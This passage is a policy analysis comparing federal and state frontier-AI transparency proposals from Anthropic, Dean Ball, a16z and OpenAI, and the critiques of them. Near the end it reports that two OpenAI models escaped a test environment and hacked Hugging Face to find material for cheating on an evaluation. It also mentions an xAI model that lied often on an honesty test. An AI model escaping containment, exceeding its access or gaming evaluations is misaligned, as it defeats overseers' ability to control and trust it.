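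Many of the disputes since then have been about what a company's own rules meant. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it rated the model's cybersecurity capability as high. Gallagher read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment at that rating. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

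Anthropic's proposal would have given an attorney general grounds to investigate both cases. But proving an intentional falsehood would have been difficult, because each company could argue that it sincerely read its own rule differently. Vague commitments would have made that defense easier.

### What Anthropic left out

Neither document requires an outside audit. Anthropic told Governor Newsom's AI working group that it supplemented its own testing with third-party testing, but it did not ask Congress to make other developers do the same.

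The proposal also would not require a developer to tell the government if a thief stole a model's weights or a model escaped the developer's control. The developer might have to revise its system card if it changed the model afterwards, but the public could hear about the incident late or not at all.

No official could delay or block a release, but the duties mostly take effect at release, when the company must have a framework in place and publish a system card. A company that used a powerful model only for its own research would therefore have to tell the public little about it.

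The framework has no preemption clause. Anthropic wrote that its proposal could apply "at the federal, state, or international level", and a text meant for all three could hardly include one. The July documents therefore do not show whether Anthropic wanted federal law to set a minimum or a maximum for state rules. If Congress had enacted the outline as written, states could probably have kept stricter rules, since a company can publish a federal safety framework and also report incidents to California.

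Anthropic clarified its position later in July, when the White House published its AI Action Plan. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, the company wrote that transparency requirements should ideally come from a single national standard. It still opposed blocking state laws that protect people from powerful AI "if the federal government fails to act". Like Amodei's article, this left room for preemption once a federal standard existed, without specifying how strict that standard would have to be.

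### The endorsement of SB 53

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, while California's legislature was still considering the bill. The company still preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but wrote that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington". The Decoder described Anthropic as the only major AI company to back the bill openly.

Anthropic's main argument was that, without a legal duty, competition would give labs with increasingly powerful models growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. A company that publishes a worrying test result is at a disadvantage against a rival that publishes nothing, and a law that requires both to publish reduces that disadvantage.

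Anthropic had been less comfortable with SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Amodei said the company had "mixed feelings" about it because precise required tests would have been too rigid and soon outdated. Like the July proposal, SB 53 avoided that problem by letting each company choose its tests.

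In other respects SB 53 was stricter than what Anthropic had proposed two months earlier. It added incident reports, summaries of the risks from internal use, a stated maximum penalty and whistleblower protection that does not always depend on a breach of law. Anthropic asked for more detail about developers' tests and safeguards than the bill required, and for regulators to have the power to update the rules, but it did not ask for outside audits. It also worried that the bill's computing threshold could miss some powerful models.

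### Objections to the proposal

The most political objection was that Anthropic wanted rules that would hurt its competitors. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Nextgov reported in *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). He was replying to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, about how powerful and unpredictable AI had become. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) describes the charge as being that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow, and so shuts out start-ups and open models.

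Amodei answered a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed to SB 53's exemption for smaller companies. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.

Sacks's charge is hard to reconcile with the July proposal's exemption for small companies. The companies the proposal would bind are mostly Anthropic's largest rivals, and several of them already published similar documents. But its example revenue threshold of $100 million is a fifth of the one California adopted, so it could have reached mid-sized developers that SB 53 does not cover. Anthropic also had a smaller advantage despite the exemption. It described the required safety framework as "akin to" its own Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, and a company without such a policy would have had more work.

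Lewandowski made a milder version of this criticism in *GLEWs Views*. He thought that exempting smaller companies while writing the major labs' existing practices into law could favor incumbents, since companies that write rules tend to shape them to suit themselves. He still preferred an imperfect law to none.

Anthropic did not deny that it wanted to codify existing practice, and noted in its announcement that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar approaches. A legal duty would make the most difference to a developer that published little or was about to stop publishing.

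A more serious objection is that each company would set the standard for judging its own conduct. Gallagher argues that companies under commercial pressure will tend to weaken their rules, and uses Anthropic as an example. Early versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if a model reached certain capabilities before the matching safeguards were ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked those capabilities, although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. In February 2026 the company dropped the commitment to pause. The July 2025 proposal would have required the company to have a safety framework but still allowed it to weaken the framework in this way, because companies may change their frameworks if they follow their stated process and publish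 the new version.

Gallagher acknowledges that outside audits would not fully solve this, because an auditor who checks a company against an undemanding framework will find that it complies. She compares the situation with US financial accounting, where the standards are written by an independent board under a federal regulator's oversight, not by the companies being audited.

Anthropic defended the framework by arguing that nobody yet knew enough to write good standards. It warned that rigid government rules would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months. It also said transparency would produce evidence about whether further regulation was necessary, which mattered because people disagreed about when, or whether, AI models could pose catastrophic risks. According to Gallagher, the policy writer Dean Ball has similarly argued that SB 53's lack of prescriptive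 rules may be a strength.

This is a good argument against writing a particular biology test into a statute in 2025. It is a weaker reason to omit incident reports or outside audits, because neither requires Congress to choose a test and both would have produced more of the evidence Anthropic wanted. The argument also weakens as knowledge improves. By June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* was calling for binding regulation that went beyond transparency.

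### The federal request of December 2025

Anthropic repeated its request to Congress on 19 December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect and eight days after Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws. It now argued that the country needed a federal transparency law for consistency, and listed much the same tenets as in July. The only substantive addition was that a company would break the law by punishing employees who raised concerns about violations, not only by lying about compliance. The July outline had only required companies to describe their own protections against retaliation, so the change would help employees in states with weak whistleblower laws.

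The request came with a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic had written to comply with SB 53 and similar rules. The framework covers cyber offense, weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. The July definition of catastrophic risk had largely left out cyber offense. The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a separate, voluntary statement of what Anthropic considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law.

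In July, Anthropic compared the legally required framework to its Responsible Scaling Policy. By December, it had given the legal role to a different document, which Gallagher calls significantly thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards. Keeping the two documents separate is defensible, since a company that could be fined for missing any goal it set itself would have a reason to set easier goals. But the duty to "develop and follow" a framework might then apply only to the less demanding document. The outline would allow this, since it lets the company decide which commitments go into the legally enforced framework.

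The December list omitted incident reporting, although Anthropic praised SB 53 in the same post for requiring it. If Congress had enacted only the listed tenets and preempted state laws on frontier AI, developers would no longer have had to report critical safety incidents to California and would have had no federal office to report them to.

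## Dean Ball's draft statute and other proposals from think tanks and investors

In early October 2025, days after California's governor signed SB 53, Dean Ball published a complete draft statute with a preemption clause, which Anthropic's 2025 proposals lacked. Ball had worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy earlier that year. Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on state-level AI laws* (2025) noted in August that he had left government and returned to writing his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He published the draft there under his own name, without naming an employer or funder.

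Ball's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* would permanently require the biggest-spending developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. Developers of widely used chatbots would have to publish how they want their models to behave. In return, states could not impose certain kinds of rules on AI developers for three years. Ball had criticized OpenAI's preemption request in March. In *Be It Enacted*, the Hyperdimensional post that explains the draft, he described its provisions as incremental steps for a country that still disagrees about what AI is and should become.

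### Relying on existing liability law

Ball saw no need for a new liability statute because the tort rules of common law, which judges develop by deciding cases, already apply to AI. These rules let an injured person sue whoever caused the harm, for instance by failing to take reasonable care. Internet services are different because a 1996 law known as Section 230 shields them from most claims over what their users post. Ball also thought courts applying a general duty of care would cope with a fast-changing technology better than fixed regulations or licences would.

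Ball had changed his mind since April, when he was a fellow at Fathom, the Mercatus Center and the Foundation for American Innovation. His paper that month, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), proposed that private bodies overseen by the government certify developers who volunteered. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of models. The October draft offers no such protection, although Ball added that the law might need profound changes in the long run.

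The draft would change tort law only slightly. Under it, a court hearing a claim about an AI system should consider how the developer distributed the model and whether anyone had "material control", meaning both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct the system in the situation that caused the harm. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can usually alter it or switch it off, but one that has released a model's weights may be unable to do either to other people's copies. The court could consider this difference, but the draft creates no presumption for or against liability.

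Lawsuits protect poorly against catastrophes because they come after the harm and a company cannot pay out more than it has. The draft relies mostly on disclosure to address catastrophic risks.

### A threshold based on spending

Under Ball's draft, a company's spending on AI research and development determines whether it must publish a safety framework. Ball had developed the case for this approach with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan before joining the White House. They argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that a law on frontier risks should cover large developers, whatever models they build. Carnegie published the paper on 7 July, the same day Anthropic released its transparency framework.

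They mainly criticized the threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in SB 1047, which California later reused in SB 53. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons through a question before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold. Reasoning models also do better when they have longer to think, but the threshold doesn't count the computing power this uses after training.

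Even counting the training operations is difficult. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed run from an earlier point, and a law would have to specify whether that computing power counts. If states set different rules, the same model might be covered in one state and exempt in another. Companies could also train models to stay just under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan considered basing coverage on dangerous capabilities instead, but thought this would give developers a reason not to look for them.

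They also pointed to risks that have little to do with any single model, such as a foreign government stealing a valuable algorithm or an employee sabotaging the company's internal safety systems. They compared AI developers to banks, which US law regulates largely as companies because a failure in a bank's processes can quickly make a safe product risky. By contrast, what a drug manufacturer does after a medicine leaves the factory rarely makes that medicine more dangerous.

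Under their approach, a company could report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in any system it was training, storing or using. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability. In the dispute over Google's Deep Think, it would not have mattered whether Google had released a new model or updated an old one. People could still disagree about whether a gain was substantial.

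One objection is that a company could avoid the threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan replied that bank regulators and courts already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among the five to ten American firms at the frontier. Another objection is that dangerous capabilities might spread to smaller developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that frontier companies would still need their own rules, but wrote that they "do not have any very good answer" about how to regulate everyone else.

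Their sample wording covers companies that spend more than $1 billion a year. Ball's draft statute reuses their definition of frontier research almost word for word but lowers the threshold to $1 billion over 36 months, or about $333 million a year on average. It also adds together the spending of companies under common control.

Ball cites Safe Superintelligence as a company the spending threshold should cover. The lab spends heavily on research and plans to release no product until it reaches superintelligence, and SB 53's revenue test would exempt it from the framework duty. However, the spending threshold would not cover a developer that passes California's computing threshold on a small budget.

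### What developers would have to publish

The draft's safety framework covers much the same matters as SB 53's, which Ball acknowledged as his starting point. The framework must describe when the company brings in independent evaluators and set criteria for stopping training or holding back a release. In *AI Federalism* (2025), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, judged the requirements slightly stronger than those in existing state laws.

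The company would still choose the criteria. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects to this feature of every frontier law and proposal it had seen by the summer of 2026. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that none of them required a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks, and that all three leading developers had retreated from or worked around their own commitments. ARI (2026) published its own federal blueprint that August. Ball had already argued that prescriptive rules on reducing frontier risks would probably cause more problems than they solved. His draft shares a weakness with Anthropic's, since an undemanding framework could satisfy either one.

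The second document is a model specification, which describes how a developer intends its models to behave. Developers would have to publish one if they make language models designed mainly for children, or if they have at least 25 million monthly users in the United States and minors could foreseeably use their products. The specification must list the rules that no user can override and explain which instructions prevail when they conflict. An annex covers minors, including parental controls, test results, and measures against sexual content and self-harm.

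Ball thought these matters concerned American families most. The separate threshold would cover a company such as Character.AI, which has popular companion chatbots but probably spends too little on research to trigger the framework duty. Ball wrote that only OpenAI published its model specification at the time.

Ball's draft omits several duties in Anthropic's proposal. It does not require a system card with each model, and it does not expressly ban false statements about compliance or require a company to follow its own framework. It also does not require incident reports to the federal government. The framework must describe how the company would report incidents "consistent with applicable law", which leaves the duty itself to other laws. The draft also has no whistleblower section, although CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found whistleblower protections in most of the state and international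 frameworks it compared.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, would enforce the duties. It could seek court orders and civil penalties, but the draft sets no penalty amounts. A violation would count as an unfair or deceptive practice, so the FTC might also argue that a company that publishes a framework and then ignores it is deceiving the public. The FTC would have to win that argument, whereas Anthropic's outline directly required companies to follow their frameworks.

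Ball was stricter than Anthropic on late corrections. Companies would have 30 days to fix minor or technical defects but would get no grace period for serious violations. He also named the FTC as an agency that could update the rules. The Commerce Department could publish voluntary technical guidance on tests and safeguards, and the FTC could make parts of it binding if its rules stayed within the purposes of the disclosure section.

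### Which state laws would give way

For three years after the law passed, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. The ban would cover only state rules on how developers build, train, evaluate or release models. States could still enforce general laws on matters such as fraud, privacy and civil rights, and could regulate the people and organisations that use AI. For example, Nevada's ban on schools using AI to do a counsellor's job would survive because it regulates schools rather than developers.

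Chatbots are a harder case, because the company that trains the model often also runs the service. A state might require chatbot companies to direct suicidal users to a crisis line. If a company could comply by adding a filter to its service, the rule would look like regulation of use and would probably survive. If the company had to retrain the model, it could argue that the state was regulating development.

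The exception for generally applicable laws is also unclear. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* reports very little agreement among experts about what “generally applicable” means, beyond the idea that such a law does not single out AI.

One word makes it uncertain whether SB 53 would survive. If "new" obligations are those that a state creates after the federal law passes, California could keep enforcing its existing law. *Be It Enacted* supports that reading, because it refers to state laws that may not "be enacted". But the draft also bars states from enforcing such laws, so a company could argue that "new" means anything beyond a developer's older legal duties. On that broader reading, the exchange would look like this:

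| State rule | Federal counterpart in Ball's draft | Likely effect on the state rule |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes, in similar detail | Suspended for three years |
| Transparency report or system card with each model | None | Suspended for three years |
| Incident reports to the state | Company describes its own reporting commitments | Unclear |
| Whistleblower protection | None | Survives |
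| Outside audits, as in Illinois | Company describes its use of independent evaluators | Unclear |
| Rules for developers on pricing and discrimination | None | Suspended for three years |
| Rules for developers on mental health | Model specification, including its annex on minors | Suspended for three years |

It is unclear whether incident reporting counts as disclosure under the draft, because its definition mentions a system's capabilities, limitations and safety assessments but not accidents. Illinois's duty to hire an auditor is not a disclosure rule, but the auditor would have little to check without the state's transparency requirements.

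### Testing the trade

Ball's draft would replace state rules on safety frameworks with a federal duty that states could not exceed. It would also block state rules on pricing and discrimination without setting a federal rule in their place, which amounts to a moratorium in those areas.

The timing also favors developers. States would lose their powers on the day the law passed, but companies would have 180 days to publish their first framework. A company that released a new model during that period would have 120 days from the release to publish. A release on day 179 could therefore delay the framework until day 299, almost ten months after the state rules stopped applying.

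After three years, the states would recover their powers, while the federal disclosure duties would continue. The public would keep the right to sue throughout. Ball told large companies that publishing the documents was a small burden in exchange for three years of preemption, especially as most frontier developers already wrote safety frameworks. Developers below the thresholds would get the same relief from state rules without publishing anything.

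It is debatable how much that relief would have helped companies in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the few states considering rules for AI developers were mostly considering transparency rules, and that other states had so far declined to copy Colorado's much broader law. Bullock found that the state laws then in force placed no significant burden on developers. On that evidence, companies would mainly have gained protection from laws that states had not yet passed. Ball thought such protection was necessary because he expected the number and variety of state laws to hold back AI's development, even if the laws did not conflict.

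Bullock wrote the most detailed critique of the draft. He thought it struck roughly the right balance and identified the laws it would displace better than other public proposals. But he called the mental health category significantly too broad. He believed Ball had meant to address laws on AI therapy, while the wording would also block harmless or useful laws on local problems. He also suggested two years instead of three, pointing out that ChatGPT had not existed three years earlier.

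When he published the draft, Ball conceded that his choice of categories was imperfect. He also stressed that states could still regulate how therapists and other professionals use AI. That answers part of Bullock's complaint, but it does not help a state that wants to change how companies design companion chatbots.

Bullock and Ball disagree more deeply about timing. Bullock wants Congress to settle its own policy before it displaces state laws. Congress can also decide that nobody should regulate something, as it did with airline fares and routes in 1978, but Bullock thinks it should do so deliberately and only on a narrow subject. Ball agreed that there was no consensus on AI policy, but he wanted three years of restraint so that the country could look for one, and he considered it an enormous risk to let states legislate in the meantime. Ball's draft fits Bullock's principle well on frameworks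 but poorly on pricing and discrimination.

### Andreessen Horowitz's roadmap

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published a much lighter proposal, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, on 17 December 2025, six days after Trump signed his order against state AI laws. The firm invests in start-ups and presented the plan as a way to help them compete with large companies. The roadmap has nine parts, ranging from child protection to energy supply, and contains no statutory text.

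Its transparency section would have developers publish "AI model facts", similar to the nutrition label on food. The facts would include the model's developer, release date, training data period, intended uses, input and output types, languages, and terms of use. Less powerful models would be exempt. The list resembles the basic report that California requires from every frontier developer, but includes no safety framework, test results or safeguards.

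The firm gave three reasons for keeping disclosure so short: paperwork burdens start-ups more than large companies, long documents may not help consumers choose a product, and the Constitution limits what the government can force companies to publish. An exemption for small companies, like the one in SB 53, would largely address the first concern. The second rests on the idea that disclosure is a service to customers. That makes sense for a chatbot's languages or licence terms, but the victims of a biological attack may never have been customers of the company whose model helped the attacker.

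To address catastrophic risks, a16z suggested that a federal office test and benchmark AI capabilities such as helping with weapons or evading human control. It did not say that developers would have to submit their models or publish the office's findings.

As in its proposal for the AI Action Plan, the firm wanted Congress to lead on model development and states to police harmful uses. The Daily Upside's *Child Protection, National Security Lead Proposed AI Laws from Andreesen Horowitz* called this a break with the idea of exclusive national oversight. The proposal would leave states more room to act than the 2025 moratorium, and a16z expressly included mental health among the areas open to them. But it is unclear whether federal "leadership" would let states add to the federal rules on development. If it would not, the proposed label would replace California's safety frameworks.

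AI Now Institute's *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* warns that weak federal standards written by industry would in effect be a moratorium, because they would stop states from passing stricter ones. It does not single out a16z, but the warning fits this part of the firm's plan. The firm's answer is that states would keep some powers, including their criminal, consumer protection and tort laws. Those laws mostly apply after someone has misused a model or suffered harm, so they could not replace a duty to test the model beforehand.

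### Shared wording in the House draft

Some of Ball's preemption language resembles the Great American AI Act, a 2026 House draft. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) quotes the House draft's definition of AI development, which includes determining "training or fine-tuning objectives" and substantially modifying a model's "weights or other parameters". Ball had used both phrases to define a developer. Both drafts also suspend state laws for three years and exempt general laws. These similarities suggest but do not prove that the House drafters knew his text.

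Bullock traces some of the House draft's transparency provisions to SB 53. Ball also modeled his draft on SB 53, so the similarity between those provisions and his is weaker evidence that he influenced the House draft. One important difference is that Ball's preemption clause is limited to four subjects, while the House draft's covers model development in general.

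## OpenAI's federal blueprint of June 2026

In March 2025 OpenAI asked for preemption in return for voluntary cooperation, but in June 2026 it proposed mandatory duties instead. Its nine-page policy paper, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), proposes a national framework based on the state frontier laws, a stronger CAISI, and a plan to help the whole government cope with AI risks. Unlike Ball's draft, the paper contains no statutory language.

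The paper's cover is dated 2 June 2026, and SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) gives that day as the release date. OpenAI's website announcement, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), is dated 3 June. President Trump also signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June, according to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

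Trump's order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified, using a classified process to measure their cyber capabilities. The order does not authorize mandatory licensing of models.

OpenAI wanted mandatory tests that covered more than cyber risks, run by civilian scientists at CAISI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, still wrote that the order "gets the balance right". SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane told Politico the company would try to persuade Trump to give CAISI the job. Ball also preferred a civilian agency. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes his warning that classified testing could become a licensing system in practice.

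### Reverse federalism and the duties on developers

OpenAI uses "reverse federalism" to mean that states first develop a common set of rules, which Congress then adopts for the whole country. The company argues that SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 already show a consensus, although the governor of Illinois did not sign SB 315 until July.

OpenAI says a federal law should contain at least seven elements. The requirements for testing and safeguards go furthest beyond the state laws. Developers would have to test for risks from cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. They would then have to "implement appropriate safeguards" and explain why any remaining risk is appropriately managed.

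A duty to have appropriate safeguards could let a regulator reject a lab's useless biology test, which a regulator cannot do under the state laws. But OpenAI does not specify who decides what is appropriate. If the lab decides, it only has to write a justification.

Developers would also have to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, with redactions for security, trade secrets and proprietary information. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an annotated copy of the blueprint from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, examines each provision. Khan considers the publication duty the easiest to enact because companies and states already have templates for it. However, she notes that developers would both write these documents and decide what to withhold from them. She recommends that a regulator receive confidential, unredacted copies.

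Large frontier developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year, as in Illinois, to check that they comply with the law and follow their own frameworks. They would have to protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders. The whistleblower protection would apply to employees in general, whereas California and Illinois protect only staff who handle safety risks.

The duty to report critical safety incidents covers only incidents "involving deployed models". In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, the models were looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI had not released either model to the public, so the reporting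 duty it had proposed a month earlier would probably not have applied. The blueprint also sets no reporting deadline and names no office to receive the reports.

The last element is accountability. Developers would face "enforceable consequences" for breaking the rules, but OpenAI suggests no penalties or enforcement agency. It does rule out "blanket safe harbors" from liability for severe harms, which it had been willing to support weeks before. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was backing SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would have shielded frontier developers from liability even if their models helped kill 100 people. Anthropic opposed the bill. The protection depended on meeting very basic transparency requirements, according to a Transformer report quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). In May, an OpenAI representative told the Illinois Senate that the company did not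 support the safe harbor.

### Why CAISI could not stop a release

The blueprint's second part mostly addresses Congress and federal agencies. OpenAI wants a statute that makes CAISI permanent, with its own funding, faster hiring, access to classified computers and a director who reports to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet official. These changes would not bind developers.

Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine a model's capabilities and safeguards and could recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would make the final decision and have to publish the findings and its response to them. Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation, and if CAISI missed it, the developer could release the model without penalty.

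Suppose Congress allows 45 days. On day 30, CAISI reports that users can easily get around a model's safeguards and get help with a dangerous pathogen. The developer can release the model unchanged on day 31, as long as it publishes the findings and explains its decision. If CAISI has no result by day 45 because it is busy with other models, the developer can also release the model, and there may be no findings to publish.

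Khan calls this "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement" (a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses). She accepts that there is a legitimate reason not to let a single government censor decide whether a company can release its product, but she argues that publication does not prevent a catastrophe and that lawsuits come after one. She is most critical of the deadline rule, because the evaluation would constrain companies least when CAISI was most overloaded. She suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead.

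Mowshowitz is less troubled by the missing veto. He thinks that if a result were alarming enough, the national security agencies would act whether or not the law authorized it, and the major labs would cooperate. That is plausible for an extreme result, but less so for one that is serious but disputed. It also relies on informal government pressure, which a statute could replace with clear rules.

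The release test would not cover a model that a company uses only internally. To fill that gap, OpenAI proposes that developers above certain capability thresholds undergo periodic technical assessments by CAISI-certified organisations. The assessors would look at powerful internal models, security, monitoring and progress toward recursive self-improvement. These assessments differ from the yearly audits, which check compliance with rules. The assessors would report to CAISI, but the blueprint does not require anyone to publish the results.

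Few qualified assessors exist, so CAISI would also have to set standards for them and help fund them. Khan asks why the government should build a private industry to assess about five companies when it could do the work itself, perhaps faster and more independently. OpenAI answers that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise rather than "a single institutional gatekeeper". That justifies allowing outside assessors, but not leaving the periodic assessments entirely to them.

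### The government-wide plan

The third part recommends government actions and would place no direct duty on developers. OpenAI wants tighter export controls on advanced chips, compatible safety rules among democracies, and investment in defenses against cyberattacks and biological threats. It also wants agencies to study ideas such as "model-containment playbooks".

One recommendation would have federal agencies stop using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognized safety evaluation. This would put indirect pressure on developers, since any company that wanted government customers would need an evaluation. Khan considers this one of the more enforceable ideas because the government controls its own purchases, but she warns that it could limit agencies to a short list of established suppliers.

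Another of OpenAI's proposals would benefit developers by giving them "legal certainty" when they share safety information with each other. Khan interprets this as a request for protection from antitrust law. Companies already have similar protection when they share technical signs of a cyberattack. Lessons about evaluations and releases are more commercially sensitive, and rivals could use these exchanges to coordinate when they release models.

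### "The same frontier safety risks"

The first part ends with a one-sentence preemption request. Once the comprehensive federal framework is in place, OpenAI wants Congress to displace state laws aimed at "the same frontier safety risks", so that the whole country has "a single national framework". OpenAI does not call this framework a maximum, but the word "single" implies that states could not set stricter rules for those risks.

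Under OpenAI's blueprint, whether a state law is displaced depends on the risk it addresses rather than the duties it imposes, such as publishing a framework or hiring an auditor. A state law that takes a new approach to cyberattacks or biological weapons could therefore lose its force even if Congress has no comparable rule.

| State law | Likely result under OpenAI's wording |
|---|---|
| SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 | Mostly lose their force, since they address the same catastrophic risks |
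| A new duty to report incidents during training or testing | Probably loses its force, although the proposed federal duty covers only deployed models |
| California's AB 1864, which makes gene-synthesis companies follow federal screening standards | Unclear: it is partly about AI-enabled biological threats but does not regulate AI developers |
| California's AB 1405, which sets rules for AI auditors | Unclear where the auditors check frontier developers |
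| Negligence claims after a catastrophe | Probably survive, because OpenAI wants to preserve liability for severe harms |
| Rules on children's use of chatbots, electricity or AI education | Survive, because OpenAI expressly leaves these subjects to the states |
| Laws on privacy, discrimination or fraud | Probably survive as different risks, though OpenAI does not mention them |

Khan expects years of litigation over the boundary unless Congress defines the phrase precisely. For example, if a state required every software company to protect its systems, a frontier developer could argue that the rule, when applied to its models, regulates the same cybersecurity risk as the federal law. A savings clause for general laws would settle much of this, but the blueprint does not propose one.

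Mowshowitz would accept a ban on state rules that duplicate specific federal ones, such as those on audits and frameworks. He thinks giving up all state action on frontier risk would be a large concession in return for modest transparency, especially if Congress never legislated on the subject again. Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode was similarly wary.

Their concern points to a tension in reverse federalism. OpenAI wants Congress to copy Illinois's audit requirement, but Illinois could not have added that requirement if Congress had made SB 53 a federal maximum at the start of 2026. Under the blueprint, states would remain "laboratories of democracy" only in areas "beyond frontier safety", and Congress and CAISI would develop any further safety rules.

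### Timing, definitions and enforcement

Khan's broadest criticism is that Congress could preempt state laws before the federal system works. Preemption can happen in a day, but the evaluation methods, auditors and measures of recursive self-improvement could take years to develop.

The blueprint only partly prevents this. OpenAI wants preemption "with this comprehensive federal framework in place", a condition it repeated in its public policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026). But "in place" could mean either that Congress has passed the law or that CAISI is ready to carry it out. Congress could copy California's publication duties and make them enforceable immediately, so the public would lose little there. The risk is greater for audits, because Illinois's audit duty starts in 2028 and a federal one might have to wait for the common standards OpenAI wants.

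Several key terms also need definitions. OpenAI does not define "severe" risk, though the testing duty and the whistleblower protection both depend on it, and gives no thresholds for deciding which developers or models the law would cover. Khan compares this to a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. Congress could borrow the state laws' definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents, but it could not do the same for recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI concedes nobody can yet measure reliably.

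OpenAI anticipated some of this criticism. It described its recommendations as guiding principles, expected others to refine the details, and wanted CAISI to take on new responsibilities gradually as it gained staff and money. But Khan points out that CAISI would develop its methods together with the companies it tests. She accepts that CAISI needs their expertise, but she wants it to publish the methods, have others validate them, and keep the final say. The blueprint includes neither those safeguards nor conflict-of-interest rules for the AI researchers CAISI would recruit.

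Mowshowitz was more positive overall. He wrote that the document "exceeds expectations a lot" and could be the minimum deal that someone worried about catastrophe might consider. He doubted it would stay that way, because Congress could water down state laws that were already weak compromises and then treat frontier risk as solved. He also feared the administration would enforce the law selectively or not at all.

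He wanted penalties that could force compliance, because fines of a million dollars mean little to companies of this size, and he thought that even a billion might not be enough alone. OpenAI's promise of "meaningful accountability" does not address that concern. OpenAI responds better to his fear of dilution by saying that the state laws should be the foundation for federal law, "not its endpoint", though this statement does not bind Congress.

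Mowshowitz also wanted the political groups OpenAI supports to adopt the same position. A day before the blueprint appeared, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) stated that the company funded no super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, and that no outside group spoke for it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had supported a super PAC called Leading the Future, but the company described that as a personal decision.

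### How OpenAI explained its change of position

OpenAI moved in stages from favouring voluntary cooperation to supporting mandatory duties. In August 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) asked Governor Newsom to let federal and international frameworks count toward compliance with state law. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 that year, but by May 2026 it was campaigning for similar laws in several large states. A Politico article reproduced by Encode (2026) calls this a "backup strategy" for a company whose preferred federal legislation had stalled. Lehane told Politico he wanted big states to "mirror each other" and create a national standard in practice. Gizmodo was more sceptical and described AI companies as trying to "work the refs".

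OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315, while three technology trade groups opposed the bill's audit requirement as premature, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*.

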